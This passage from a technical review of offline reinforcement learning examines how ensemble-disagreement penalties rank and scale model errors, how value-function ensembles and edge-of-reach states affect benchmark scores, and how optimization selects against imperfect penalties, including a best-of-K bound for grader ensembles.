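Correlations don't measure scale, and the scale of these penalties varied a lot. Penalties that take a maximum over members tend to grow with the ensemble, so a weight λ tuned for seven networks is too large for twelve. An automated search over the penalty type, λ, the rollout length and the number of networks selected values of λ from 0.21 to 39 across twelve datasets, often with rollouts of more than 35 steps, much longer than MOPO's. Lu and colleagues also tried a single setting for all datasets, with 20-step rollouts and a rule that adjusts λ during training to hold the average penalty near a fixed value. This setting had an average benchmark score of 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO. Longer rollouts may help partly by reducing a problem that short rollouts cause in the value function even when the model is perfect.

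### A robot trained inside its own model

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, also used a disagreement penalty to teach a real four-legged robot, ANYmal D, to walk at commanded speeds. They trained the policy only inside a dynamics model learned from recordings, with no physics simulator.

Their model describes the robot by 45 numbers, including its velocities, joint positions and motor torques, and predicts them 50 times a second. A recurrent network, the trunk, keeps a running summary of the last 32 steps. Five small sets of heads take this summary as input, and each set outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. During training, the model forecasts eight steps ahead from its own predictions, so that it learns to limit the build-up of errors. The penalty is λ times the spread of the five means.

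Li and colleagues plotted this spread along a long forecast and found that it rose with the prediction error. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. They then varied λ. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model by exploiting its errors, but under the real dynamics the robot often collided with things or could not walk. At 2.0 or above, the robot stood still or made small, useless movements. At 1.0 it walked well. The useful values of λ therefore lie between 0.5 and 2.0, and Li and colleagues list this need for tuning among their method's limitations.

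They also compared their method with several others on a robot arm, a humanoid and the four-legged robot, all in simulation. It did best overall, and its advantage was largest for walking. The same algorithm without a penalty produced walking policies that fell over or collided, which is direct evidence that the penalty improves behavior.

For the real-world test, the robot collected about an hour of data, or 180,000 steps, by walking within a marked area under an existing policy. Li and colleagues trained a new policy on these data, and their video shows the robot walking with it. They believe it is the first locomotion policy to work on hardware after being learned entirely from offline data by a model-based method.

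The recordings came from a competent policy and contain no falls or collisions. The authors say this narrowness largely explains why the model performs reasonably when trained only on real data. But the model never saw the events a cautious robot most needs to avoid, so any protection against them comes from keeping the robot near its recorded gait.

### Good ranking, poor coverage

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the uncertainty estimates of this model, which later versions of its paper call the uncertainty-aware Robotic World Model. Singh rebuilt the dynamics model, checked that its outputs and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, and tested both new models and the trained network that Li and colleagues released.

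The released data consist of ten 20-second episodes of walking, which Singh divided into 20 stretches of 400 steps. In each stretch, the model reads 32 true states and then forecasts up to 368 steps from its own predictions. Li and colleagues train policies on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds. No file records which data the released network was trained on, so its training data may have included the test episodes.

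The spread ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the total error at 100 steps. The number of steps since the start of the forecast also predicts error to some extent, but the spread predicted it better at every forecast length from eight steps on. On 70 shorter stretches, the spread also predicted error better than the size of the model's predicted movement did (linear correlations of 0.68 and 0.40).

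Some of this success arises because both error and spread tend to rise during any forecast. When Singh removed the average effect of the step and of the stretch, the linear correlation between error and spread at 100 steps was 0.39. At 8 and 32 steps, it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The spread is therefore a less reliable guide to which moments within a rollout have unusually large errors.

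The spread was also far too small. The table compares it with the error over all steps up to each forecast length. For a calibrated Gaussian forecast, the average error is 0.8 times the spread, and 68% of true values lie within one spread of the prediction and 95% within two.

| Steps forecast | Average error ÷ average spread | Within one spread | Within two spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% | 30.1% |
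| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% | 19.8% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 7.2% |

Reaching 68% coverage would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 for a one-step forecast, 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368. A larger λ could make up for a constant factor, but not for one that grows during the rollout. The released network may also look better here than it would on new data. In Singh's own models, the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on held-out ones.

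The one-step row matters most for MOPO's theory, which requires the penalty to cover the error of each single prediction from whatever state the rollout has reached, not the error accumulated since the start. Singh points out that a ratio that grows with forecast length is therefore not in itself a failure of the penalty. But the spread is too small even when the input is a true state and no error has accumulated. Singh's own models had the same problem to a lesser degree, with an average one-step error about twice the spread on the two episodes withheld from training.

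### Why the spread is too small

Part of the one-step shortfall may be error that all members share, which the spread of their predictions doesn't measure. The network's design makes this worse because the members differ only in their heads, and the trunk they share contains 89% of the parameters behind each member's state prediction. If the trunk's output omits some information, none of the five heads has it.

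Singh measured the cost of sharing by training five complete networks separately and comparing them with five-headed ones on the two held-out episodes.

| Steps forecast | Error ÷ spread, shared trunk | Error ÷ spread, separate networks | Within one spread, shared trunk | Within one spread, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 36% | 50% |
| 8 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 14% | 23% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 8% | 15% |
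| 368 | 13.0 | 5.1 | 6% | 15% |

At 100 steps, separate networks halved the ratio of error to spread. About 71% of the improvement came from a larger spread and the rest from more accurate predictions. These two episodes contain only four independent stretches, but when Singh held out each of the ten episodes in turn, the ratio fell by a similar factor of 1.8. The separate networks also have 3.5 times as many parameters and were trained on the data in different orders. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the improvement was not statistically significant. Sharing a trunk thus raises the ratio by up to a factor of two here, and coverage with separate networks is still far below 68%.

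The second cause is that the released evaluation code averages the five predictions at every step and feeds the average back into the single trunk. Suppose a robot moves 1.2 units per step, and two members predict 1.1 and 0.9. After one step, their average is off by 0.2 and their spread is 0.1. After 100 steps on the average prediction, the forecast is 100 and the truth is 120, an error of 20. But both members started the last step from the same point, so their predictions still differ from the average by only 0.1. If each member had continued from its own predictions, they would have reached 110 and 90, a spread of 10, and the error would still be twice the spread, as it was after one step.

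When Singh let each member of the released network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, and the gap between spread and error shrank by about three quarters on a logarithmic scale. Five separate networks, each continuing from its own predictions, reached 60% on the four held-out stretches, and three such networks reached 48% in the larger repetition. The 4.6% figure comes from the evaluation code. Singh did not test the code that generates rollouts for policy training, which follows one member in each simulated environment.

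The variance heads failed for a different reason. The likelihood objective penalizes a variance that is too small. The released code instead draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and squares its distance from the true value y. The expected result is

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the true noise. In the released network, the predicted σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. Li and colleagues had taken its low value as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness.

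Singh tested the explanation on artificial data whose noise varied by a factor of 25. A variance head of the released kind, trained with the released objective, gave a σ that was about 22 times too small and almost constant. With the likelihood objective, the typical σ was right, but it followed the changes in noise only weakly. The collapse does not affect the robot's penalty, which does not use the variance heads. MOPO's original penalty is computed from such heads, so it would nearly vanish in a model trained this way. The mistake seems rare. Of ten public code repositories that use this type of variance head, only one includes the faulty objective, as an option.

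Singh also tried to correct the scale afterwards by multiplying the spread by a separate factor for each forecast length. With factors fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, the share of outcomes within one spread of the released network's forecast came within ten percentage points of 68% at every length. At 100 steps, only 84% of outcomes fell within two spreads, instead of 95%, because very large errors, which matter most to an agent that has to avoid disasters, were more common than in a Gaussian.

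The correction worked less well on episodes that a model had not seen in training. Only 72 of 180 checks were calibrated, even though coverage across all episodes was 67% at 100 steps. The factors fitted for one model did not transfer to another. Fitting them also requires recordings of what really happened, which exist for the familiar gait but not for the actions the agent is meant to avoid.

These results come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the dataset was small, about 0.13% of the amount used to train the original model. Singh trained no policy, and so did not measure how much a badly scaled penalty harms behavior. The results are compatible with Li and colleagues' success on the robot, because a policy can do well with a spread that ranks states correctly if someone has tuned λ and the policy stays close to the recorded gait. But tuning λ at familiar states gives little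 evidence about whether the penalty is large enough elsewhere, and the two studies do not settle that question.

### Random actions

The 0.90 correlation applies to ordinary walking, since all the episodes came from the same kind of policy. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compares familiar and unfamiliar actions on a simulated running cheetah. It studies latent world models, which turn camera images into a list of numbers called features and predict how the features will change. In one family, PreJEPA, five separately trained predictors share a fixed image network.

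Vakalis measured whether disagreement among the five predictors ranked their errors correctly over five steps. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, the rank correlation was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). When the actions were random, it was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080), so a penalty based on this disagreement would have ranked those predictions by error about as well as chance. These correlations do not show whether disagreement was higher overall for random actions. If it was, the penalty could still push an agent back toward familiar actions.

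A further experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, at four distances from the task policy's data. Disagreement tracked error less well as either moved farther from that data, so the penalty's ranking was best close to the data, where the agent needs it least.

Vakalis added distance from the training data to the uncertainty estimate by averaging disagreement, expressed as a percentile, with a score for that distance. This slightly improved the ranking of errors in PreJEPA, by 0.024. She then applied the formula unchanged to two other families of models.

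| Model family | Disagreement alone | Disagreement and distance | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The combined score did slightly worse than disagreement alone in both families, and distance alone did much worse. These correlations pool situations and actions at various distances from the data, so they do not contradict the near-zero figure for random actions in PreJEPA. They are consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that distance and model error are different things, and they show that disagreement can remain useful over a mixed set of inputs. Vakalis tested only this formula, on one task, and recommends retesting any such correction for each new family of models.

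A penalty that averages over all features may also miss an error that matters if most features are nearly right. Vakalis applied the same small changes of action in the real simulator and in three LeWorldModel networks, and compared the effects on the cheetah's speed after five steps. The networks' predictions were worse than predicting no effect. Their overall change in features was close to the true change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. But the small part of the change that determines speed pointed in largely the wrong direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. PreJEPA's five predictors did not show this severe pattern, although they too predicted effects less accurately than the best available comparison.

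The study tested short forecasts in simple simulated tasks and did not train a pessimistic agent, so it does not show how much the poor ranking would reduce an agent's return.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

After an unfamiliar action, the penalties on a rollout's later steps depend on which states the model predicts next. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams* using the recurrent state-space model, the image-based dynamics model of the Dreamer family of agents. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next internal state.

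In each run, they started 50-step rollouts from the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. To measure the true error, they trained a decoder that converts the model's internal state into body positions and ran the same actions in the simulator.

In rollouts from unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the error in body position kept growing. Plots of the internal states suggest that this happened because the rollouts moved back toward regions well covered in training, even though the simulated body was somewhere else. When an ensemble predicted physical states directly, its forecasts from unfamiliar states became unstable and its disagreement stayed high.

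The model also systematically overestimated rewards during these rollouts. Berger and colleagues say this is because the familiar regions are the ones where a trained agent does well. For example, when a robot has lost its balance, the model tends to predict that it will end up running properly again.

The ensemble's estimates for the later steps are correct in a narrow sense, because predictions from familiar internal states are well supported. The error is in the earlier transition that took the rollout from a bad situation to a good one, so the penalty on that transition must offset all the false reward that follows. Suppose that after some action the real robot falls and earns nothing more, while the imagined robot recovers and earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the imagined future is worth about 100. The penalties on the few steps with high disagreement must then add up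 to about 100, because the later steps incur almost no penalty. MOReL's hard cutoff would handle this case better, provided that the disagreement exceeded its threshold before the rollout returned to familiar states.

Berger and colleagues chose their unfamiliar states by high disagreement, so the experiment leaves out unfamiliar states on which the members agreed from the start. They describe the drift toward familiar regions as an observation because their evidence comes largely from inspecting plots. They did not train a policy with a penalty. Vakalis looked for a similar drift in PreJEPA and found that predicted futures moved toward the training data and away from the real futures, but the results did not meet all the criteria fixed in advance. Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from how such models learn their internal states. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone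 would not remove it.

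## Ensembles of value functions

Even with a perfect dynamics model, the agent would still have to estimate how much each predicted state is worth. It does this with a Q-function, and an error in the Q-function's estimate for one untried action can spread to its estimates for actions that the records cover well.

### How one wrong value spreads

A Q-function learns through Bellman updates. Take a recorded step in which action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′. The update moves the estimate Q(s,a) toward a target:

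target = r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the current policy would choose in the next state. The network learns one of its estimates from another, which researchers call bootstrapping.

The action a comes from the records, but π(s′) may not. If the records contain nothing like π(s′), no update corrects its estimated value, and the error passes into Q(s,a). An error of ε becomes γε at the recorded action, γ²ε one step before that, and so on. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 adds about 90 to a value ten steps earlier and about 37 to one a hundred steps earlier.

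The error can also compound. A network uses the same weights for every input, so raising Q(s,a) often raises Q(s′, π(s′)) too, which raises the next target. If Q(s′, π(s′)) rises by 1.05 whenever Q(s,a) rises by 1, then with a discount factor of 0.99 each round multiplies the error by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and the values grow without limit.

In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) measured how much this hurts performance. They ran soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm, on 18 datasets from D4RL, the usual offline benchmark. The datasets come from three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. SAC averaged 16.2 on the same 0-to-100 scale as UWAC's scores, and it scored below 10 on most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

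### Taking the lowest of many estimates

SAC already has a weak form of pessimism, because it trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target (clipped Q-learning). An and colleagues changed only the number of Q-functions, from two to N. The target is then the reward plus γ times the lowest of the N estimates, and the policy is also trained to maximize the lowest estimate. With N chosen for each task, the average score rose to 84.5, compared with 73.7 for the previous leader, CQL, which explicitly lowers the values of actions outside the data.

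The minimum, as a proxy for a lower confidence bound, implies a penalty weight. If the N estimates behave like independent draws from a Gaussian, their expected minimum is about the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple depends only on N. The approximation that An and colleagues use gives these values:

| Number of Q-functions | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
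| Implied penalty weight | 0.60 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

Adding networks is an inefficient way to raise λ, since going from 10 to 500 only doubles it. In a HalfCheetah run with ten networks, taking the minimum of their value estimates penalized random actions much more heavily than recorded ones, and adding more networks widened the gap.

The number of networks that plain clipped Q-learning needed varied widely between tasks. The last column of the next table shows how many it needed with the diversity term that An and colleagues added.

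| Task | Networks, plain clipping | Networks, with diversity term |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20 (100 for expert data) | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |
| Robot hand, twirling a pen | 100 | 20 |
| Robot hand, three other tasks | 100 | 50 |

These settings produced the reported scores, but some datasets needed fewer networks. Five or fewer were enough for data that were saved throughout a policy's training and contain many kinds of behavior.

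### Why the estimates agree just outside the data

An and colleagues traced the need for many networks on Hopper to the gradients of the Q-functions with respect to the action. Each gradient points in the direction in which the Q-function's estimate rises fastest. On one Hopper dataset, the policy performed much worse when the networks' gradients pointed in similar directions.

Suppose all the networks give a recorded action the same value. A short distance k away, in direction w, each estimate changes by k times the part of its gradient that lies along w. If the gradients are nearly parallel, the estimates change together, and their spread stays small even though nobody tried the new action. With gradients scaled to length 1, An and colleagues prove that in at least one direction

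variance ≤ k²·ε·(N − 1)/(N·d)

where d is the number of values that make up an action, and the two least similar gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 − ε.

An ensemble can have little spread in the worst possible direction, the one the policy follows. Suppose an action consists of two numbers, and two networks have gradients of length 1 that point 10 degrees to either side of a common direction. Moving one unit along the common direction raises both estimates by 0.98, so the spread is zero. Moving one unit at right angles to it raises one estimate by 0.17 and lowers the other by 0.17. The policy moves along the common direction because that increases the estimates, and taking the minimum of the two applies no penalty there.

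An and colleagues do not derive why the gradients align, but the training setup may explain it. Every network fits the same targets at the same recorded actions, and the objective does not specify how the values should change between those actions.

The remedy, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds the average similarity between pairs of gradients, multiplied by a weight η, to the training loss. On Hopper this cut the number of networks from as many as 500 to 50. The reduction was smaller for the other robots, as the table shows, and the average score hardly changed (85.2 against 84.5). With the number of networks held at 50, an agent trained on Hopper data from a half-trained policy scored 7.3 without the added term and 101.6 with it.

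An and colleagues also tried to increase the spread of the values directly at recorded actions, but this failed. On expert data from Walker2d, the return was at most 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, so the penalty was almost as large for familiar actions as for random ones. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5.

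EDAC adds a term that pushes the value functions' gradients apart at every recorded action, even where the data contain many similar actions. Some of the resulting spread therefore reflects η, the weight on this term, rather than a lack of data. On Hopper data from a random policy, which cover many different actions, the score fell from 25.3 without the term to 6.7 with the η that worked on the other datasets.

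### Pessimism during training or after it

EDAC's networks all learn from the same target. Most ensemble methods did this when Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, reviewed them, and they argue that it can turn the penalty into a bonus. They compare two procedures, both of which end by scoring an action as the ensemble's mean minus its spread:

- With independent targets, each network learns from r + γ times its own estimate of the next action. Pessimism enters only after the values have passed backward through the records.
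- With shared targets, every network learns from r + γ times the pessimistic estimate of the next action, so pessimism enters at every update.

In a simple example of how shared targets can go wrong, each Q-function is a straight line fitted to the targets at two recorded inputs, 0 and 1. Its prediction at input 2 is therefore twice the target at 1 minus the target at 0. The target at 0 depends on an untried next action, for which the networks' estimates have a spread of 4 after discounting.

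With shared targets, pessimism lowers the target at input 0 by 4 for every network, so every line predicts 4 more at input 2. The lines are identical, so subtracting their spread changes nothing, and the pessimistic procedure raises the estimate by 4. With independent targets, the networks keep their different targets at input 0, so their predictions at input 2 have a spread of 4, and subtracting that spread lowers the estimate by 4.

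Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks. Let C be a matrix whose entries give the change in the prediction at each next action when the target at each recorded step rises by 1. Let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which carries such changes back through the records, and let dᵢ be the part of network i's predictions that comes from its random starting weights. After many updates, the two penalties are

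independent targets: spread of (B·dᵢ)

shared targets: B·(spread of dᵢ)

The penalty from independent targets can't become a bonus, because a spread is never negative. But B can have negative entries, as it did for the straight lines, so multiplying it by a list of positive spreads can give a negative number. Independent targets still leave any shared error in the mean.

A simulation of 1,000 small random problems with linear Q-functions tested whether the reversal occurs outside specially chosen cases. Each problem had 25 recorded steps, and states and actions of 30 numbers each. After runs in which the updates could diverge were removed, the shared penalty was a bonus for at least one next action in 221 runs. Because 25 steps leave a linear model with 60 inputs largely unconstrained away from the data, this result shows that the reversal can happen easily but not how often it happens in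 practical problems.

They also built a one-dimensional world in which the policy always moves right and the records have a gap in the middle. With independent targets, the spread was large for states from which the policy would have to cross the gap, including well-recorded states to the left of the gap, and small for states to the right. A pessimistic agent needs this because an action may lead to danger many steps later. Shared targets gave a similar lower bound in this world, so they do not always fail.

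### Benchmark results for independent targets

Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, MSG, trains the Q-functions independently, and its policy maximizes the mean of their estimates minus 4 or 8 times the spread. On the three simulated robots, MSG was about as good as earlier methods. Its large gains came on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. The recorded routes are arbitrary, so the agent has to join pieces of different routes.

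| Method | Large maze, first dataset | Large maze, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| IQL (best earlier result) | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| MSG, 4 networks | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| MSG, 64 networks | 72.6 | 71.4 |

Versions of MSG with shared targets, which differ from it by two lines of code, failed completely on the medium and large mazes, whether they used 4 or 64 networks.

On the simulated robots, shared targets that used the mean minus the spread did worse than a single network. With 4 networks, shared targets that used the minimum matched MSG, but with 64 their performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues succeeded with shared minimum targets and up to 500 networks, but they chose the number of networks for each robot, and in their method that number also sets the strength of the penalty. MSG sets the strength separately, so using 64 networks did not hurt it.

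The ensemble was not always enough by itself. MSG has an optional term, similar to CQL's, that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this term can be necessary when the data are narrow, for instance when they contain only expert behavior. They suggest that an ensemble cannot accurately predict the results of poor actions without data on them.

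Training sixty-four separate networks also ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tested three designs from image classification that need less computation. A multi-head network shares all its layers except the last, a second design feeds several copies of the input through one network, and a third gives each member a small adjustment to common weights. The third did reasonably well on the simulated robots, but all three failed on the mazes for most settings. Sharing layers may be one reason, since Singh found that a shared trunk shrinks the spread of a dynamics model, but the maze experiments did not isolate this effect.

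### States that serve only as targets

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the problem of bootstrapping from untried actions reappears elsewhere in model-based agents, even though they seem to avoid it by being able to try any action inside the learned model.

They replaced the learned dynamics model with the simulator's true physics and changed nothing else. The usual theory predicts better results, since the model no longer makes errors. The uncertainty penalties become zero, because there is nothing left to be uncertain about. MOBILE, a leading method whose penalty comes from disagreement within a dynamics ensemble, then gave these scores:

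| Dataset | Learned model, with penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, varied data | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, varied data | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 87.7 | 7.2 |
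| Walker2d, varied data | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, half-trained and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The cause is that imagined rollouts are short and start from recorded states, so the agent can reach some states only on the last step, whatever actions it takes. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. They appear in Bellman updates only as the next state s′, so the updates use their values to compute targets but never correct those values.

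In a simple example, the states form a row numbered 0 to 4, and the records cover states 0, 1 and 2. In states 0 to 3 the robot can stay, for a reward of 1, or move one state to the right, for a reward of 0. In state 4 it has fallen and earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, and state 4 is worth 0.

Rollouts last two steps and the model is perfect. Starting from state 2, the agent can reach state 3 after one step and state 4 after two. It therefore acts from state 3 and learns from the result, but the rollout always ends on arrival at state 4. Suppose the Q-function happens to value state 4 at 50. Bellman updates then produce these values:

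| State | True value of staying | Learned value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 40.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 45 |

The policy now walks to state 4 from every state and falls. More training doesn't help, because no rollout starts or continues from state 4. A dynamics penalty of any weight doesn't help either, because every predicted transition is correct. Three-step rollouts would fix this case by letting the agent experience state 4, but in a larger world they would mostly move the edge of what the rollouts reach further out.

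The values can also explode. If the network's extrapolation keeps the value of state 4 more than 1/0.9 = 1.11 times that of state 3, each update of state 3 raises both. In the benchmark experiments without a penalty, Q-values grew beyond 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the rewards in the learned model were below 10 and no higher than the true ones, so model error can't explain the explosion.

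Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a two-dimensional world, using the true dynamics and 10-step rollouts in a 30-step episode. The estimated values exploded, and the policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled, the agent learned a successful policy.

### What dynamics penalties were doing on the benchmarks

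Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties raised benchmark scores mostly by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the recorded states, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so penalizing model uncertainty also discourages the agent from visiting edge-of-reach states. As evidence, they report modest correlations (0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets) between MOPO's penalty and the variance of an ensemble of Q-functions, which is high at edge-of-reach states.

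This is compatible with the earlier evidence that dynamics penalties rank model errors well. A penalty can detect errors even if its high score comes from something else, especially on benchmarks where short rollouts of the learned models are already accurate. But a high score on these tasks is then weak evidence that the penalty protects an agent from errors in its learned model.

The experiment is partly artificial, because anyone with a perfect model could simulate whole episodes and avoid the problem. Sims and colleagues kept the rollouts short to change one thing at a time. They state their conclusion for all methods with dynamics penalties, but it fits those with short rollouts best. MOReL, which uses a HALT state and rollouts of up to 500 steps, relies much less on the value of the last state.

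Their remedy, RAVL (reach-aware value learning), drops the dynamics penalty and uses the minimum over an ensemble of Q-functions, usually ten, with EDAC's diversity term. In the two-dimensional world, the ensemble's variance was much higher at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets in the table above, and with learned models it roughly matched MOBILE. RAVL uses shared minimum targets, the design Ghasemipour and colleagues criticize, and the experiments did not test independent targets.

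RAVL does not protect against errors in the dynamics model. If rollouts visit a wrongly predicted state early enough, every Q-function trains on the wrong prediction, and their estimates can all agree. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that dynamics errors may occur together with the problem RAVL addresses in other environments, and suggest combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty there. On tasks with camera images, they kept a dynamics penalty because it improved RAVL's results.

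A later study, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removes the penalty and lengthens the rollouts. Longer rollouts reduce the effect of an error in the final state's value, which is multiplied by γ^H after H steps. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 adds 95 to the first state's target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and less than 1 after 512. The study's agent, NEUBAY, follows one of 100 dynamics models at a time and ends a rollout when the models' disagreement exceeds the highest level in the recorded data. Rollouts often lasted between 64 and 512 steps.

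NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on 12 D4RL datasets from the same three robots, compared with 83.6 for the best method with explicit pessimism. It did much worse with stricter cutoffs, which shorten the rollouts. Its average was 69.6 when rollouts ended at the 99.9th percentile of recorded disagreement, 45.1 at the 99th and 22.5 at the 90th. In the runs that collapsed, the estimated values were far above the agent's actual returns. This supports the account by Sims and colleagues with learned models instead of perfect ones, although it does not repeat their experiment. NEUBAY still depends on disagreement, but uses it to decide when to stop trusting the model.

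Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper data collected by a half-trained policy. But on the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty tested cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. The researchers chose the agent's other settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real environment.

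## What optimization does to an uncertainty penalty

Most tests of uncertainty estimates use inputs that researchers picked, such as recorded steps, random actions or photographs from another dataset, but a pessimistic agent picks its own by searching for the highest penalized score. On HalfCheetah, the penalties that Lu and colleagues tested ranked errors less well on policies that exploited the dynamics model, even though those policies had trained without a penalty. A policy that trains with the penalty can also find actions for which the penalty is too small.

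### Selection against the penalty

An action's penalized score has three parts:

score = true value + prediction error − λ·spread

A search for the highest score therefore favors good actions, overrated actions and actions with a small spread. A small spread does no harm if the prediction is accurate.

A search tends to pick overrated options, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. According to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), maximizing a lower confidence bound avoids the curse. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes pessimism as accepting more underestimates in return for fewer overestimates. But the bound has to hold for every option the search considers, and good average coverage does not ensure that.

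Suppose an agent has 10,000 candidate actions, whose predicted rewards follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 99% of them, the true reward is 0 and the ensemble's spread is 1, so the estimates are well calibrated. The other 1% are disasters with a true reward of −100, but the ensemble members make similar predictions for them, so the spread is only 0.1. Over all the candidates, 67.6% of true rewards lie within one spread of the prediction. This is close to the ideal 68%, so a coverage test would detect almost no miscalibration. The table gives the chance that the highest-scoring action is a disaster.

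| Penalty weight λ | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 81% |
| 4 | 84% | over 99.9% |

Without a penalty, the agent picks a disastrous action no more often than a random choice would. The penalty lowers the scores of the other 99% of actions but barely lowers those of the disasters, so a larger penalty weight λ or a longer search makes the outcome worse.

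The example is unfavorable to the penalty because the disasters have smaller spreads than the ordinary actions. This can happen in practice, as Fellaji and Pennerath found image classifiers that were less uncertain about unfamiliar pictures than about familiar ones. A better penalty might catch most of the disasters, but the search could still choose any it missed.

### A bound for the best of K candidates

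Afrin and Shihab bound how much a search can gain from errors. Their setting is a language model that writes K responses to a prompt, from which an ensemble of graders picks the one with the highest average score. The overstatement is that response's score minus its true quality, and on average

overstatement ≤ b + √(2·v·log K)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and b is an error that affects every response to the prompt equally, so it doesn't change which response is selected. For Gaussian errors, v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean score.

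The proof assumes only that the mean of e^(t·z) is at most e^(t²v/2) for every number t, where z is the remaining error of a candidate's average score. Gaussian errors with mean zero and variance v satisfy this with equality. For any positive t, the largest of K errors is at most 1/t times the logarithm of the sum of all the e^(t·z). The mean of this bound is at most (log K)/t + t·v/2, and choosing the t that minimizes this expression shows that the largest error is at most √(2·v·log K) on average. The candidates' errors need not be independent.

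| Candidates K | Bound for v = 1 | Average largest of K independent Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Going from 10 to 10,000 candidates doubles the bound, because log 10,000 is four times log 10. The average largest error grows more, by a factor of 2.5, because the bound is loose when K is small.

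The ensemble would have to cut v to a quarter of its value to cancel the doubling. In the earlier example of five members with an error correlation of 0.8, averaging cut the variance by only 16%, which lowers the bound by 8%.

A second bound limits how much worse the chosen response is than the best of the K. Because the chosen response has the highest score, its quality is lower by at most the amount its error exceeds the best response's error. The average loss in quality is therefore at most 2·√(2·v·log K).

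The slow growth with K depends on the assumption about z. If the chance of an error larger than x instead falls as 1/x³, the variance is still finite, but the largest of K errors is typically around the cube root of K, which is 2.2 for 10 candidates and 21.5 for 10,000. Searching a thousand times as many candidates then multiplies the largest error by ten instead of about two. The two cases can have the same variance, so even an accurate estimate of it does not show which one applies, and Afrin and Shihab warn that heavy-tailed errors can make a bound computed from that estimate far too optimistic.

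### Search that learns from the scores

The basic bound covers candidates drawn from a fixed distribution, but a reinforcement learning algorithm uses past scores to decide what to try next. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to such adaptive search, provided that, given everything seen so far, the next candidate's error still averages zero and satisfies the assumption about its tail.

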